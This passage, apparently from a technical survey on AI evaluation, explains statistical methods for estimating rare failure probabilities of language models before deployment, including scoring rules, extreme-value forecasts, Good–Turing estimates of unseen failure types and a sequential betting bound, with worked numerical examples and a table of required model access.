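The same paper proposes a way to score estimates of rare probabilities. Let q be the true probability and p̂ the estimate. The penalty adds up the distance from q at every value t between q and p̂, multiplied by 1/(t + ε)^α. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to estimate too low, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low compare as follows:

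| α | Which error costs more |
|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | Too high, by a factor of 100 |
| 1.5 | Neither |
| 2 | Too low, by a factor of 4.8 |

Which method does better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the two penalties were roughly equal, splitting did better than the strongest existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. The existing method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to estimate too high.

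Another method uses a small test to forecast failures among many more requests. Each request has its own failure probability, and the highest among a million requests is usually much higher than the highest among a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how the largest failure probability grows with the number of requests. It reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested.

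A simple version of the calculation uses y = −ln x, where x is a request's failure probability, so dangerous requests have a small y. It assumes that among the most dangerous requests, the share with y below any value t is proportional to t^b. If the highest failure probability in a test of 1,000 requests is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, the values of y are 13.8 and 17.4, which gives b = 10. For a million requests, the smallest y should be about 13.8 × 1,000^(−1/10) = 6.9, so the forecast for the highest failure probability is about 0.001.

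The forecast is sensitive to a few observations. If the tenth highest probability had been 10⁻⁷, the forecast would be about 0.00017, a sixth as large. The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test, and that no new kind of request behaves differently from the tail seen so far.

These methods need different kinds of access to the new model:

| Method | Quantity estimated | Access to the new model |
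|---|---|---|
| Reweighting settings | Average reward | None, if the new rule is explicit |
| Reweighting old replies | Average quality | Probabilities of given replies |
| Replaying conversations | Failure rates above about 1 in 200,000 | New replies |
| Correcting scores with old ratings | Average rating | New replies |
| Simulating the environment with a diffusion model | Average reward | New actions and internal representations |
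| Importance sampling of outputs | Very small failure probabilities | Probabilities of given replies |
| Splitting | Very small probabilities of one token | Internal states |
| Extreme-value forecasts | Highest failure probability among many requests | New replies or their probabilities |

Evaluating a new model by weighting old replies requires the new model's probability of each reply, which is the numerator of that reply's weight. A log of the old replies doesn't supply this, even if it records every propensity.

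### Failure types that no test has shown

All these methods except the search for new behaviours in replayed conversations require a definition of failure. A new model may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to define. A classic estimate of how likely this is comes from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

probability that the next run shows a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of runs

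If 100,000 runs reveal six types of failure, four of them only once, the estimated probability that the next run reveals a new type is 4/100,000, or 0.00004. This estimate assumes a fixed number of runs, so a developer who checks it after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop too early.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new type that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that this chance is at least u. In the simplest form, the stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + u after each run without a new type and by u after each run with one. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The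 developer can therefore reject the claim whenever the stake reaches 20.

If no new types appear, this takes about 3/u runs, or 30,000 for u = 0.0001. A single new type loses nearly all of the stake, so the full method averages over smaller bets and keeps starting new ones, which requires more evidence. On records of real coding agents, its bounds were tighter than those from two versions of the Good–Turing method. Li and colleagues also extend the method to tests whose tasks differ from those in real use and to automatic labels that are sometimes wrong.

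The bound covers all unseen types together, whereas Williams and colleagues set a limit for each type separately. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit of about 700,000 real conversations would find any that occurred at least ten times. The audit found none, so they concluded that each type was rarer than about 0.003 per cent. Ten types just below that limit would together affect about one reply in 3,500.

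Li and colleagues' method requires runs of the system under evaluation. With logs alone, a developer can calculate the bound for the old policy and multiply it by the largest possible weight, as with a log that contains no failures. For the refund decision, the largest weight is 10. For two models that write 300-token replies, it is so high, if it is finite at all, that the result would exceed 1.
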